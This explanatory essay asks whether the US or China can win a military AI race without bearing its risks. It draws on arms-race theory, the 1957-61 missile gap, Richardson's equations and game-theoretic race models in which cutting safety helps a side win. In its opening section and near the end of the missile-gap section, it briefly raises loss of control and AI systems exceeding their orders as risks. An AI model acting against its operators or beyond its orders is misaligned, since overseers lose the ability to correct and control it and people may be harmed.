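# Can the United States or China win a military AI race without bearing its risks?

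## What winning means, and who bears the risk

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, for example to pick out targets in drone footage, steer aircraft or boats without a pilot, sort intelligence reports, or draft plans for a headquarters staff. The United States and China are the main rivals, and each government treats a lead over the other as a source of security. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance", as Peter Quaranto writes for the Kroc Institute, a peace research centre at the University of Notre Dame. Two months later, US intelligence agencies judged in a threat assessment that the Chinese government aims to displace the United States as the world's leading AI power by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026).

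The technology could also cause disasters. A faulty system might fire on the wrong target and start an exchange of attacks that neither government wanted. A very capable system might act against the intentions of the people who run it, and they might fail to stop or correct it in time, which is usually called loss of control. Some of these disasters would harm both rivals, whichever one caused them, and the chance of such an event is a shared risk. So it matters whether the leader (the rival ahead in the technology) escapes the shared risk by being ahead, or only gains an advantage over the laggard (the rival behind) while both stay exposed.

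### Three races under one name

People who speak of "the AI race" may mean a contest to field military AI, to lead in general-purpose AI, or to build superintelligence, and winning means something different in each.

A country wins the contest over fielding if its armed forces fight better because of AI. Hegseth called this goal an "AI-first" fighting force. Inventing the technology is only a small part of it, as Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first US policy on autonomous weapons, told *80,000 Hours* podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025. He said that in most military revolutions, the armies that did best were those that worked out how to use a tank or an aeroplane, and they did not need to have it first. He also doubted that anyone could tell who was ahead. Analysts can count aircraft and tanks, but nobody knows whether one side's software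 for directing a swarm of drones is better than the other's until the two meet in battle. A government that overrates its own software may start a war because of that misjudgement.

General-purpose AI means the large models that companies train for every kind of work and that armed forces then adapt. Winning here would mean having the most capable models and the industry to run them. The Cipher Brief cites estimates that openly released Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to seven months, but cautions that China also has unreleased models that outsiders cannot measure. Scharre thought a gap of this size meaningless for war. If the AI that the US armed forces use is "charitably" five years behind the frontier, and perhaps ten, then a year's lead among the laboratories does not reach the battlefield. China can also pass civilian technology to its forces through military-civil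 fusion, its policy of moving technology, people and money between industry, universities and the military. And Chinese firms may not be aiming for the best model. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes developers who compete in other ways, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of what the government wants from them.

Scharre himself made a good argument for the other side in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He expected the larger advantages of AI to come from civilian uses, since productivity gains compound, and he cited the industrial revolution as a precedent. In 1790 Europe and India each held about a quarter of world manufacturing and China about a third. By 1900 Europe held 62 percent, China 6 percent and India less than 2 percent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. A lead in a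 general-purpose technology can evidently become military power on a huge scale, but in this case it took a century and the lead was far longer than seven months.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human performance in almost all intellectual work. Nobody is known to have built it. Winning this contest would mean building it first and using it to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all rivals. A head start of a few months might matter a great deal if the first such system could widen the gap faster than a rival could close it. Yet this is also the contest in which the idea of a winner is most doubtful. In *The Race to What?*, a commentary on the case for keeping the United States ahead of China, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country would lead in, by how much and for how long. Bauschard also asks why anyone should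 assume that the United States would still control AI if it grew powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy, alliances and logistics.

People can switch from one of these contests to another in an argument without anyone noticing. Neither a few months' lead in chatbots nor the prospect that superintelligence would upend the balance of power shows that the American or the Chinese army fights better with AI today, though both the lead and the prospect are real.

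### Whether there is an arms race at all

In an arms race, two or more rivals build up military power faster than they otherwise would because of what the others build. Scholars often add a threshold. Scharre took his from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 required that military spending grow abnormally fast in two or more states at the same time. Rivalry, not domestic causes, must drive the growth, and the states must have roughly comparable capabilities and closely connected foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25. The Anglo-German naval race before the First World War and the nuclear race of the Cold War are the standard cases.

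Scharre granted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about rivalry and comparable strength, but he found little military spending on AI. Bloomberg Government, which tracks federal spending, had counted $5 billion for AI research and development in the US defence budget for fiscal year 2020, or about 0.7 percent of the total. Four years later, he gave Rodriguez a figure of about 1 percent, from a Bloomberg count that was already a couple of years old, and said that this was "not even a priority", despite what defence leaders claimed. He called the contest an "adoption competition".

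Wallace's test measures growth, which AI's small share of the budget doesn't show. But the share does determine how much growth in AI spending adds to the total. If AI makes up 0.7 percent of the budget, doubling AI spending raises total spending by 0.7 percent, an increase too small to notice.

The Pentagon plans to exceed these numbers in fiscal year 2027. The Department of War, as the Trump administration has renamed the Defense Department, requests $1,450 billion in total, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). It wants $29.5 billion, about 2 percent of the total, for AI computing under its AI Arsenal initiative (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*). Drones and other autonomous or remotely operated systems account for $74.2 billion, or 5 percent, in the department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Adding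 the two shares would not give an accurate total for AI, because people steer many of these drones by remote control and the categories may overlap.

Most of the jump comes from one office, the Defense Autonomous Working Group. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports a request of $54.6 billion for the group, which had $225.9 million the year before. That increase alone would raise the US defence budget by roughly 5 percent, as much as Wallace considered normal for growth in the whole budget.

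The US defence budget request alone does not show that an arms race has begun since Scharre wrote. The whole request is about 42 percent above the previous year's budget, far over Wallace's threshold, but it is only a request. Hegseth said on 14 October 2026 that roughly $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems is part of a $350 billion package that Congress has yet to approve, as MeriTalk reported in *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). The House has passed a resolution that proposes $60 billion for the package, mostly to replace munitions and pay for current conflicts. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends what the committee calls the largest annual discretionary investment in defence in US history in real terms, but puts that sum at 3.22 percent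 of national income, well below the Cold War average. Much of the money would go to ships, missiles and missile defence, and part of it is due to the war with Iran. Wallace's definition also requires abnormal growth on both sides, caused by their rivalry.

The figure of 1 percent therefore no longer reflects what the Pentagon is requesting. Scharre's description of a competition over adoption has held up better. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study to identify eight bottlenecks that hinder the Pentagon's efforts to get AI to its forces. Money is an obstacle even in a year of record requests. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) points out that commands mostly buy planning software from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance, and that the Iran war has drained those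 accounts. In June 2026 the White House ordered faster adoption of AI, then asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funds without a dedicated line for the software. The missing line is easy to check, but Lackey's remedy deserves some suspicion because, as he discloses, his employer sells such software.

Scharre also worried that talk of an "AI arms race" could itself persuade governments to cut corners on testing so as to field systems before a competitor does. He did accept the term in a looser, biological sense, in which predator and prey keep adapting to each other with no lasting gain for either. Armed forces that automate more decisions because their rivals do could similarly end up in an "arms race in speed" without any jump in spending.

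### The security dilemma

The underlying problem, a security dilemma, is much less doubtful than the label. In a security dilemma, what one state does to make itself safer makes its rival less safe, so the rival responds and both may end up worse off. This can happen even if neither side wants a war or misjudges the other. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the standard account in a 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*.

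Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether other states can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. If they can, a state that only wants to be safe can build fortifications without alarming its neighbour, while a state that buys the means of invasion reveals its intentions. But when the preparations look alike, the neighbour can't distinguish a peaceful state from an aggressor and has to prepare for the worse possibility, which makes it look like an aggressor too. Jervis thought the dilemma was most severe when attack also has the advantage, because waiting to learn the other state's intentions is then dangerous.

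Military AI fits the bad case in that its offensive and defensive uses are hard to tell apart. A satellite can photograph missile launchers, but the same data centre can train software to intercept missiles and software to guide them, and a photograph would not show which. The American drone request includes $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. That single budget line covers both one-way attack drones and defences against small drones, so it is unclear what a Chinese planner should infer from it.

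It is less clear whether AI favours attack. Scharre gave Rodriguez examples that point in opposite directions. Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats and sank or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. On land, drones seem to have helped freeze the front, because neither army can gather troops for an assault without the other seeing them.

The two governments already interpret each other as Jervis would have predicted. American officials present their programme as deterrence. The state-run Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, in *AI’s unbound sprint demands governance with purpose* (2026), calls it a bid for "unchallenged military dominance" and contrasts it with a 2021 Chinese position paper that renounced the pursuit of absolute military advantage. American intelligence officials see a coordinated Chinese strategy to overtake the United States.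 A promise in a position paper is easy to make, and according to The Cipher Brief China is fielding autonomous drones quickly, so Washington has no reason to take the renunciation at face value. Beijing likewise has no reason to take American talk of deterrence at face value.

None of this shows that arming is a mistake. Scharre drew on the scholar Charles Glaser, who noted that it is not obviously bad for a state to gain security by making another less secure. A less secure rival may be easier to deter. Arming is sometimes rational even when the rival is sure to respond, though at other times restraint or arms control would serve the state better. The rival's response can cancel the first state's gain and leave both with the expense, or it can make war itself worse. In the First World War, fear of French work on poison gas helped spur Germany's own, and gas increased the suffering of soldiers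 on both sides without giving either a significant military advantage.

### A worked example

A small game shows when racing makes sense and what the winner gains. The game is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from any published study.

Two states each choose to race or to hold back. If only one races, it wins and gains W, while the other loses L. If both race, each wins half the time. Racing can also cause a disaster in which each state loses C. The probability of disaster is q if one state races and p, which is higher, if both do. In this example, W and L are 10, p is 0.3 and q is 0.2. The table gives the average result for each state at three values of C.

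| Cost of disaster (C) | Both hold back | Both race | Sole racer | State that holds back alone | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0 | (W − L)/2 − pC | W − qC | −L − qC | |
| 40 | 0 | −12 | 2 | −18 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 80 | 0 | −24 | −6 | −26 | Stag hunt |
| 120 | 0 | −36 | −14 | −34 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

When C = 40, racing brings 2 and restraint 0 if the rival holds back. If the rival races, racing brings −12 and restraint −18. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get −12, although both would have preferred the 0 from mutual restraint. The mutual race is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Even the state that comes out ahead in the mutual race averages 10 − 12 = −2, which is worse than the 0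 it would get if neither raced.

At C = 80 a state's best choice depends on its rival. If the rival holds back, restraint yields 0 and racing −6. If the rival races, racing yields −24 and restraint −26. This is a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint and a mutual race are both Nash equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it puts the chance that its rival will do the same above 25 percent. A state that races alone wins outright, but its −6 is still worse than the 0 of mutual restraint.

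At C = 120 the disaster is so severe that restraint is the better choice even against a rival that races, with a payoff of −34 compared with −36 for racing. The borders between the three games are at C = 50, where W equals qC and racing alone no longer brings a net gain, and at C = 100, where the extra danger from a second racer, (p − q)C, equals the average gain from joining the race, (W + L)/2.

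The second border explains much of the disagreement between advocates of racing and advocates of restraint. Someone who dreads the rival's victory will set L higher. If L rises from 10 to 30 and C stays at 120, racing is again the better choice for a state whose rival is racing (−46 against −54). Two people can therefore agree about the danger and the logic but disagree about whether to race, because they differ on how bad a world led by the rival would be.

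The game is heavily simplified. It has one round, the disaster harms both sides equally, neither side can observe the other before choosing, and neither can spend money on safety to reduce q. Real governments can also choose among many positions between racing and holding back. No one knows C, p or q for military AI, even roughly, so the two governments could believe they are playing different games.

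### What would have to be true for a winner to be safe

The winner's risk in the example is a single term, the probability of disaster multiplied by the loss it would cause. Winning adds W to the winner's payoff but does not change that term. A winner would escape the risk only if two further conditions held.

One is that the leader has time to make its own systems safe, and uses it. At C = 80, the sole racer breaks even only if q falls from 0.2 to 0.125, and it keeps nearly all its prize only if q falls close to zero. The lead must be long enough to test and correct the systems before they go into service, and the government must be willing to use it for testing rather than for getting further ahead.

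The other is that the rival's systems no longer endanger the leader. The rival would have to stop, be unable to field anything dangerous, or make its systems safe. American planners have not been counting on the last. In a passage that Scharre quotes, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, expected Russia and China to field AI systems with less rigorous testing than American ones. It also warned that unsafe systems could set off an unintended conflict. If the commission was right, the United States could win the race, test every system it owned, and still be drawn into a war by a Chinese system that malfunctioned.

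## The missile gap of 1957 to 1961: answering a lead that did not exist

The nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union is the best-documented precedent for a technological race between two great powers. From 1957 to 1961, the United States believed it was behind when it was ahead.

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. Within weeks the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many American officials concluded that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, far more ICBMs than the United States. This supposed lead became known as the missile gap.

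### How the estimates went wrong

*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history released in 2011, traces the error to a shortage of evidence. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted this as fact, with little other evidence. That August a panel of missile experts had expected to find 20 to 30 test flights since its last meeting but counted 15, so it judged the pace of the programme "deliberate" and dropped the idea that the Soviets were making a crash effort.

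The forecasts still stayed high because the Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, and analysts assumed that they would deploy it widely. But crews could not keep the missile fueled for long, and it needed enormous support facilities, so Soviet leaders deployed very few and waited for a smaller successor. The analysts based the low end of their forecast on the output of one factory and the high end on two. The head of Air Force intelligence forecast even more missiles for the later years because he believed that Moscow wanted decisive superiority.

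The table compares the forecasts that the agencies approved in February 1960 with the numbers that analysts later established. The September 1961 figures come from the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the intelligence estimate that ended the controversy.

| Soviet ICBM launchers | Agencies, February 1960 | Air Force, February 1960 | Agencies, September 1961 | Actual |
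|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (in September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | 91 |

By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch locations and confirmed only the test range. This baffled CIA analysts. They estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, who would be hard to hide. The Air Force thought the search had missed the missiles. In May Soviet forces shot down a U-2 spy plane on its way to photograph suspected sites, and U-2 flights over the Soviet Union stopped. The next estimate, in August 1960, carried 36 dissenting footnotes. Parkinson and Potter judge that these supported the short-term interests of the individual military services.

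Satellite photographs settled the matter. A satellite from the secret American Corona programme brought back the first usable ones that same month, and by the summer of 1961 better pictures had revealed two Soviet ICBM complexes. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the CIA and the British, had meanwhile told them that the gap was a hoax. In September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, which was probably still too high.

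### What the United States built anyway

In mid-1961 the United States had 42 ICBMs, about ten times the Soviet number, and 80 Polaris missiles on submarines. These figures come from *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, which reached the White House shortly after 23 September 1961. Robert McNamara proposed expanding the combined force from 122 missiles to 1,887 by mid-1967, while the Air Force and Navy wanted 3,569.

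McNamara knew by then that there was no gap. He estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 to 50 launchers and saw no crash programme. But much of the American build-up was already under way. Of the $8.9 billion needed for long-range nuclear forces in fiscal year 1963, $6.9 billion came from decisions made in earlier years. McNamara was also hedging. He expected 200 to 400 Soviet ICBMs in mid-1964, but his plan would match even the Air Force's worst case of about 850.

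He refused to build a force that could disarm the Soviet Union in a surprise attack. He argued that such a force was almost certainly infeasible, since American forces had no prospect of destroying Soviet missile submarines at sea. Moscow would also likely find it intolerable, which risked provoking an arms race. He saw the security dilemma clearly but still recommended a fifteenfold increase. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs and 656 Polaris launchers, according to *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* (1967).

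### How far the Soviet build-up was a response

The Soviet Union had 91 ICBM launchers in mid-1963 and roughly 1,500 by 1972, when the United States had 1,054. Some of this growth was probably a reply to the American programme. The agencies predicted in September 1961 that the growing number of hardened American missile sites would increasingly affect Soviet plans. According to an official comment on the size of the Minuteman force, published by the Office of the Historian, 950 missiles would be just as effective as 1,200 in causing the Soviets to harden and disperse their own. Many historians also think Khrushchev placed missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to offset the American lead, which would mean that the lead helped cause the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

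But American missile-building does not fully explain the Soviet programme. The agencies believed that work on a second generation of missiles had begun in about 1958, and that Soviet leaders already wanted several hundred launchers. In 1965 McNamara saw no sign that the Soviets wanted a nuclear force as large as the American one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente*. Yet they kept building after the Americans stopped, and eventually had more ICBMs than the United States.

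The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) used 51 declassified American predictions to challenge the belief that Washington always overestimated Soviet forces. He argued that after the missile gap, it usually predicted too few missiles. The National Institute for Public Policy's *The "Action Reaction" Arms Race Narrative* (2021) also disputes that American restraint would have ended the race, but the institute advocates nuclear modernisation and missile defence, so it has a stake in that conclusion. The American build-up seems to have affected the pace of the Soviet build-up and the hardening of Soviet missile sites more than the Soviet decision to build.

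There is clearer evidence that the United States reacted to the Soviet Union. Podvig (2008) writes in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* that the United States began a massive build-up in the late 1970s largely because of Soviet modernisation. He does not think the American fear behind the build-up was well founded.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, developed the standard mathematical model of such a race. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives it as two equations for the arms x and y of two states:

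dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side is the rate at which a state's stock of arms changes. This rate rises with the rival's stock (with coefficient k for the first state and l for the second) and, because arms are a burden, falls with the state's own stock (with coefficients a and b). The constants g and h represent grievances that would lead each state to arm even if its rival had no arms.

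Suppose the two states are identical, with a = 1, k = 0.5 and g = 1. Their stocks stop changing when 0.5x − x + 1 = 0, so both settle at 2. If neither reacted to the other, k would be 0 and both would settle at 1. Reacting to each other therefore doubles both stocks without giving either state an advantage.

The settling level is g/(a − k), which rises steeply as k approaches a. With a and g both equal to 1, it reaches 10 at k = 0.9. If k exceeds a, there is no stable level. At k = 1.5, two states with equal stocks x each add 1 + 0.5x per unit of time, so their stocks keep growing at an increasing rate. For states that differ, the race is stable only if ab is greater than kl.

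The example reproduces the missile gap if the first state overestimates its rival's stock by 3 units while the rival estimates correctly. The first state then settles at 4 and the rival at 3. The first state is ahead, but it thinks the rival has 6 and so believes it is behind. The rival has gone from its original 2 to 3 in response to a build-up that began with a mistake. In the model, both would return to 2 if the first state discovered its error, but in 1961 most of the money was already committed.

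A race also becomes unstable if the delay is too long, even when ab is greater than kl. Faria and Martynyuk (2026) show this in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, where each state responds to the two stocks as they were some time ago, to allow for the time that intelligence work, debate and construction take. Any small difference between the two states grows into ever wider swings, with each taking the lead in turn, once the delay passes a limit, which in the example is about 1.05 units of time. How long that is in years depends on a, which nobody has measured for the missile race.

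Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The evidence that real states follow them is thin. Smith reports that most surveys find little support for them in military spending over time. India and Pakistan fitted better than most between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Steady growth in spending on both sides is also poor evidence that they are reacting to each other, because each might be spending more for its own reasons.

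### Whether anyone won

The German peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith cites, argued that national armaments policy drives arming from within. Much about the missile gap fits his argument. Influential senators, including John Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, supported Air Force generals who warned of Soviet superiority. The size of the force also had little to do with need. Gordon later told Johnson, in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, that by 1969 American forces could be expected to meet their goal of "assured destruction" without any Minuteman missiles. That goal was to be able to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society even after a Soviet first strike.

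Richardson's model can give the same final stocks whether states arm for internal reasons or in reaction to each other. Two states with k = 0 and g = 2 also settle at 2, as in the earlier example. But complete disarmament by one state would cut its rival's stock from 2 to 1 if the rival were reacting, and leave it at 2 if the rival's arming came from within. On Senghaas's account, the armed services and their suppliers may gain from the arming, but a lead over the rival is mostly a by-product.

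Others hold that the build-up made deterrence stronger. Missiles in hardened silos and submarines are much harder to destroy in a surprise attack than bombers on a runway, so each side has less reason to strike first in a crisis. Wohlstetter argued that the main technical changes had made American forces less vulnerable and cheaper, and had increased political control over them. This is a strong argument for better-protected missiles, but it does not justify building so many. McNamara calculated in 1961 that, in the middle case, his planned force would absorb a Soviet attack in 1967 and still destroy 79 percent of the floor space of Soviet urban industry. The much larger force that the services wanted would destroy the same 79 percent. Both sides could also have deterrence at the same time, so neither gained it by beating the other.

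The argument that the race exhausted the Soviet economy is the only one of these with a clear winner. In Richardson's terms, the burden was heavier for the poorer state. Historians disagree about how much military spending contributed to the Soviet collapse, and the burden did not stop the Soviet Union from overtaking the United States in ICBMs. Penkovsky had warned that the Soviets might manage this because a single party directed their whole economy. Even if the argument is right, the victory came three decades after the missile gap, and Americans lived under the threat of nuclear war until then.

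The United States was still vulnerable even when its lead was greatest. In September 1961, US intelligence agencies judged that the 10 to 25 Soviet missile launchers posed a grave threat to a number of American cities.

### A treaty about things that satellites could count

In the 1960s both countries also worked on anti-ballistic missiles, which would shoot down incoming warheads. Such defences encourage a race in offensive weapons, because the other side can add warheads until enough get through. In 1961 McNamara was already planning decoys and multiple warheads in case the Soviets built such a defence.

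The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defense sites each, with no more than 100 interceptors per site. A 1974 protocol cut that to one site each. A companion agreement to the treaty froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years.

Both agreements were possible because each government could count the other's launch sites and large radars, which stay in one place and take years to build. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide these sites from them. A government that can see a violation early can wait for one before acting. McNamara had made this argument to Kennedy in 1961. A new Minuteman missile then took about 26 months from order to service, and McNamara was confident of spotting a larger Soviet build-up in time to respond. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near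 Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that broke the treaty. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and tore the radar down.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) objects that supporters presented the treaty to the Senate as a way to end Soviet ICBM deployment, and that American restraint on defence did not lead to Soviet restraint on offence. The offensive race did continue. The launcher freeze did not limit how many warheads each missile carried, and both countries fitted their missiles with more. But neither country built a nationwide missile defence in the 30 years before the United States withdrew in 2002, so neither needed to add still more warheads to overcome the other's defence.

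Military AI is harder to limit in this way because nobody can count software from orbit. An army can copy a new targeting program onto thousands of drones without building anything visible to a satellite. About a year after Corona returned its first usable photographs, the United States knew that Khrushchev's boast was false. A false belief about who leads in AI could last much longer, and waiting for proof would be riskier.

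False alarms brought real danger, but a Minuteman missile stayed in its silo unless people decided to launch it. The missiles the United States did not need cost a great deal of money but otherwise mostly sat idle. An AI system rushed into service to close an imaginary gap, however, might pick the wrong target or exceed its orders without anyone deciding that it should.

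## A model in which cutting safety helps to win

Richardson's equations describe how many arms two states build but leave out how safe those arms are. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, includes safety in its model of a race between teams of AI developers. A team can get ahead by taking fewer precautions, but if it wins, it faces the danger it accepted to do so. The paper first appeared in 2013 as a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. It is about a race to build the first very powerful AI, but the mathematics applies equally well to two states.

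### The rules of the race

Each team's capability, c, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams never switch theirs on, so their precautions don't affect the danger.

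A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If a rival wins and its AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse the team considers a rival's victory than its own. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

A team that drops every precaution gains exactly 1 point, so a capability lead of 1 equals everything a team could gain that way. Nobody knows how much time dropping every precaution would really save. If it saved a year, a lead of 0.4 would be about five months, and the estimated gap of three to seven months between openly released Chinese models and the best American ones would be a lead of 0.25 to 0.58. If it saved only three months, the same gap would be a lead of 1 or more, and the leader could take every precaution without losing.

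### What a lead buys

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. The laggard then wins, and its payoff is about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays when

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader's safety can therefore be no higher than Δ/e, because any extra precaution would make it worthwhile for the laggard to undercut the leader. If Δ is at least e, the leader can be completely safe.

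With a lead of 0.4 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the probability of disaster is 60 percent. If the leader tried for 0.6, the laggard could win with a safety of just under 0.2. Even that small chance of success is better for the laggard than a victory by the leader, which gives it nothing. At e = 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.8 and the probability of disaster falls to 20 percent.

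The leader wins in both cases, but it would also have won if both teams had taken every precaution, so the race only adds danger. At e = 0.5 the average payoffs are 0.8 for the leader and 0.4 for the laggard, whereas complete safety on both sides would give them 1 and 0.5. The leader can't secure the higher payoffs alone, because if it took every precaution, the laggard would cut its own safety to just under 0.6 and win.

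The winner always bears the risk it accepted in order to win. A large lead shrinks that risk, which is a real argument for racing. At e = 1, doubling a lead from 0.4 to 0.8 would cut the probability of disaster from 60 to 20 percent. But in the model, states get their leads by chance rather than by racing. A state that tries to widen its lead may provoke its rival into trying harder, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites a related model in which a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high.

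More competitors also increase the risk. If all capabilities are known, with µ and e both at 1, the average risk is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. This is a problem for a government whose own companies are racing one another as well as China. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides a little evidence on how people behave in such a race. Participants played in pairs, choosing between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and had a higher immediate payoff. It also raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or drawing, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful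 with a maximum of 90 percent than with 60, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict unsafe choices either.

In unplanned analyses, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, which is consistent with the model. This second effect is uncertain because it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). The setback affected only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment provides little evidence about behaviour when a risk is shared.

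### Why knowing more can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because teams knew their budgets and staff but not how hard the problem was. In the second, each team knows only its own capability. In the third, all capabilities are public. The table gives the results for two teams. The maximum safety level is 1.

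| What each team knows | Winner's safety | Risk at e = 1, µ = 1 | Risk at e = 0.5, µ = 1 | Risk at e = 1, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capability | µ/(2e) | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability, c | c/(1 + e) | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | Δ/e | 67% | 42% | 42% |

A team that knows nothing has to choose one level of safety, s, for every race it might be in. If it cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and replacing the rival's victory with its own is worth se. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε in the half of races the team would have won anyway. The gain, seε/µ, equals the loss, ε/2, when s = µ/(2e), which is complete safety at e = 0.5 and µ = 1.

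When teams know each other's capabilities, they can cut safety in exactly those races where a small cut decides the winner. This knowledge makes the leader safer when the teams are far apart, but close races are more common than lopsided ones. With µ = 1, the average lead is only a third, and three in four races have a lead of less than a half. At e = 1, the winner's average safety is therefore a third, compared with a half when both teams are ignorant.

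If each team knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak teams. A weak team rarely wins, so it loses little by being reckless, and it can still win if its rival is even weaker. As µ grows, capability counts for more relative to recklessness, and two weak teams are less likely to meet. Raising µ from 2 to 4 at e = 1 cuts the risk in this case from 33 to 8 percent. When all capabilities are public, the same change cuts the risk only from 42 to 23 percent, because two strong teams can still be close in capability.

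More secrecy between the United States and China would not necessarily make the race safer. When a team already knows its own strength, seeing its rival's can lead it to take fewer risks, as at e = 0.5 and µ = 1, and in that case secrecy does not help. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust rivals would need for any agreement to slow down.

### When luck also decides the race

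In the model so far, the team with the highest score wins for certain, however small the difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose article the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* printed in 2024, thought this unrealistic for research, where a weaker laboratory may stumble on the answer first. In their version, two states race for a dangerous military technology, and a state whose score is higher by d wins with probability

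1/(1 + exp(−md)).

Here m, called decisiveness, is the rate at which better performance turns into a better chance of winning. At m = 0, each side has a 50 percent chance of winning regardless of score. A 0.1 lead in score gives a 62 percent chance of winning at m = 5, 73 percent at m = 10 and 99 percent at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the result approaches that of the 2013 model.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous because the same cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by more. Take two states that know they are equally capable, with e = 1. A tiny cut of ε raises a state's chance of winning by mε/4, and winning is worth s, so the gain is mεs/4. The loss is again ε/2. The gain equals the loss when s = 2/m, so both states are completely safe at m = 2, but the probability of disaster is 60 percent at m = 5 and 80 percent at m = 10.

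Armstrong and colleagues found that at high enmity the race is more dangerous when capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this holds only in decisive races. In an example with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones when m is above about 6, and less dangerous when it is below. The danger under public knowledge comes from close races, in which each state thinks that a small cut in safety will decide the winner. When luck plays a larger part, a small cut affects the outcome much less, and both states quickly become more careful. Weak states that don't know their rival's capabilities change their behaviour more slowly. Total ignorance is at least as safe as private knowledge throughout.

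Revealing capabilities therefore lowers the risk when progress is uncertain or the states turn out to be far apart, but raises it when they are close together and the next step is clear.

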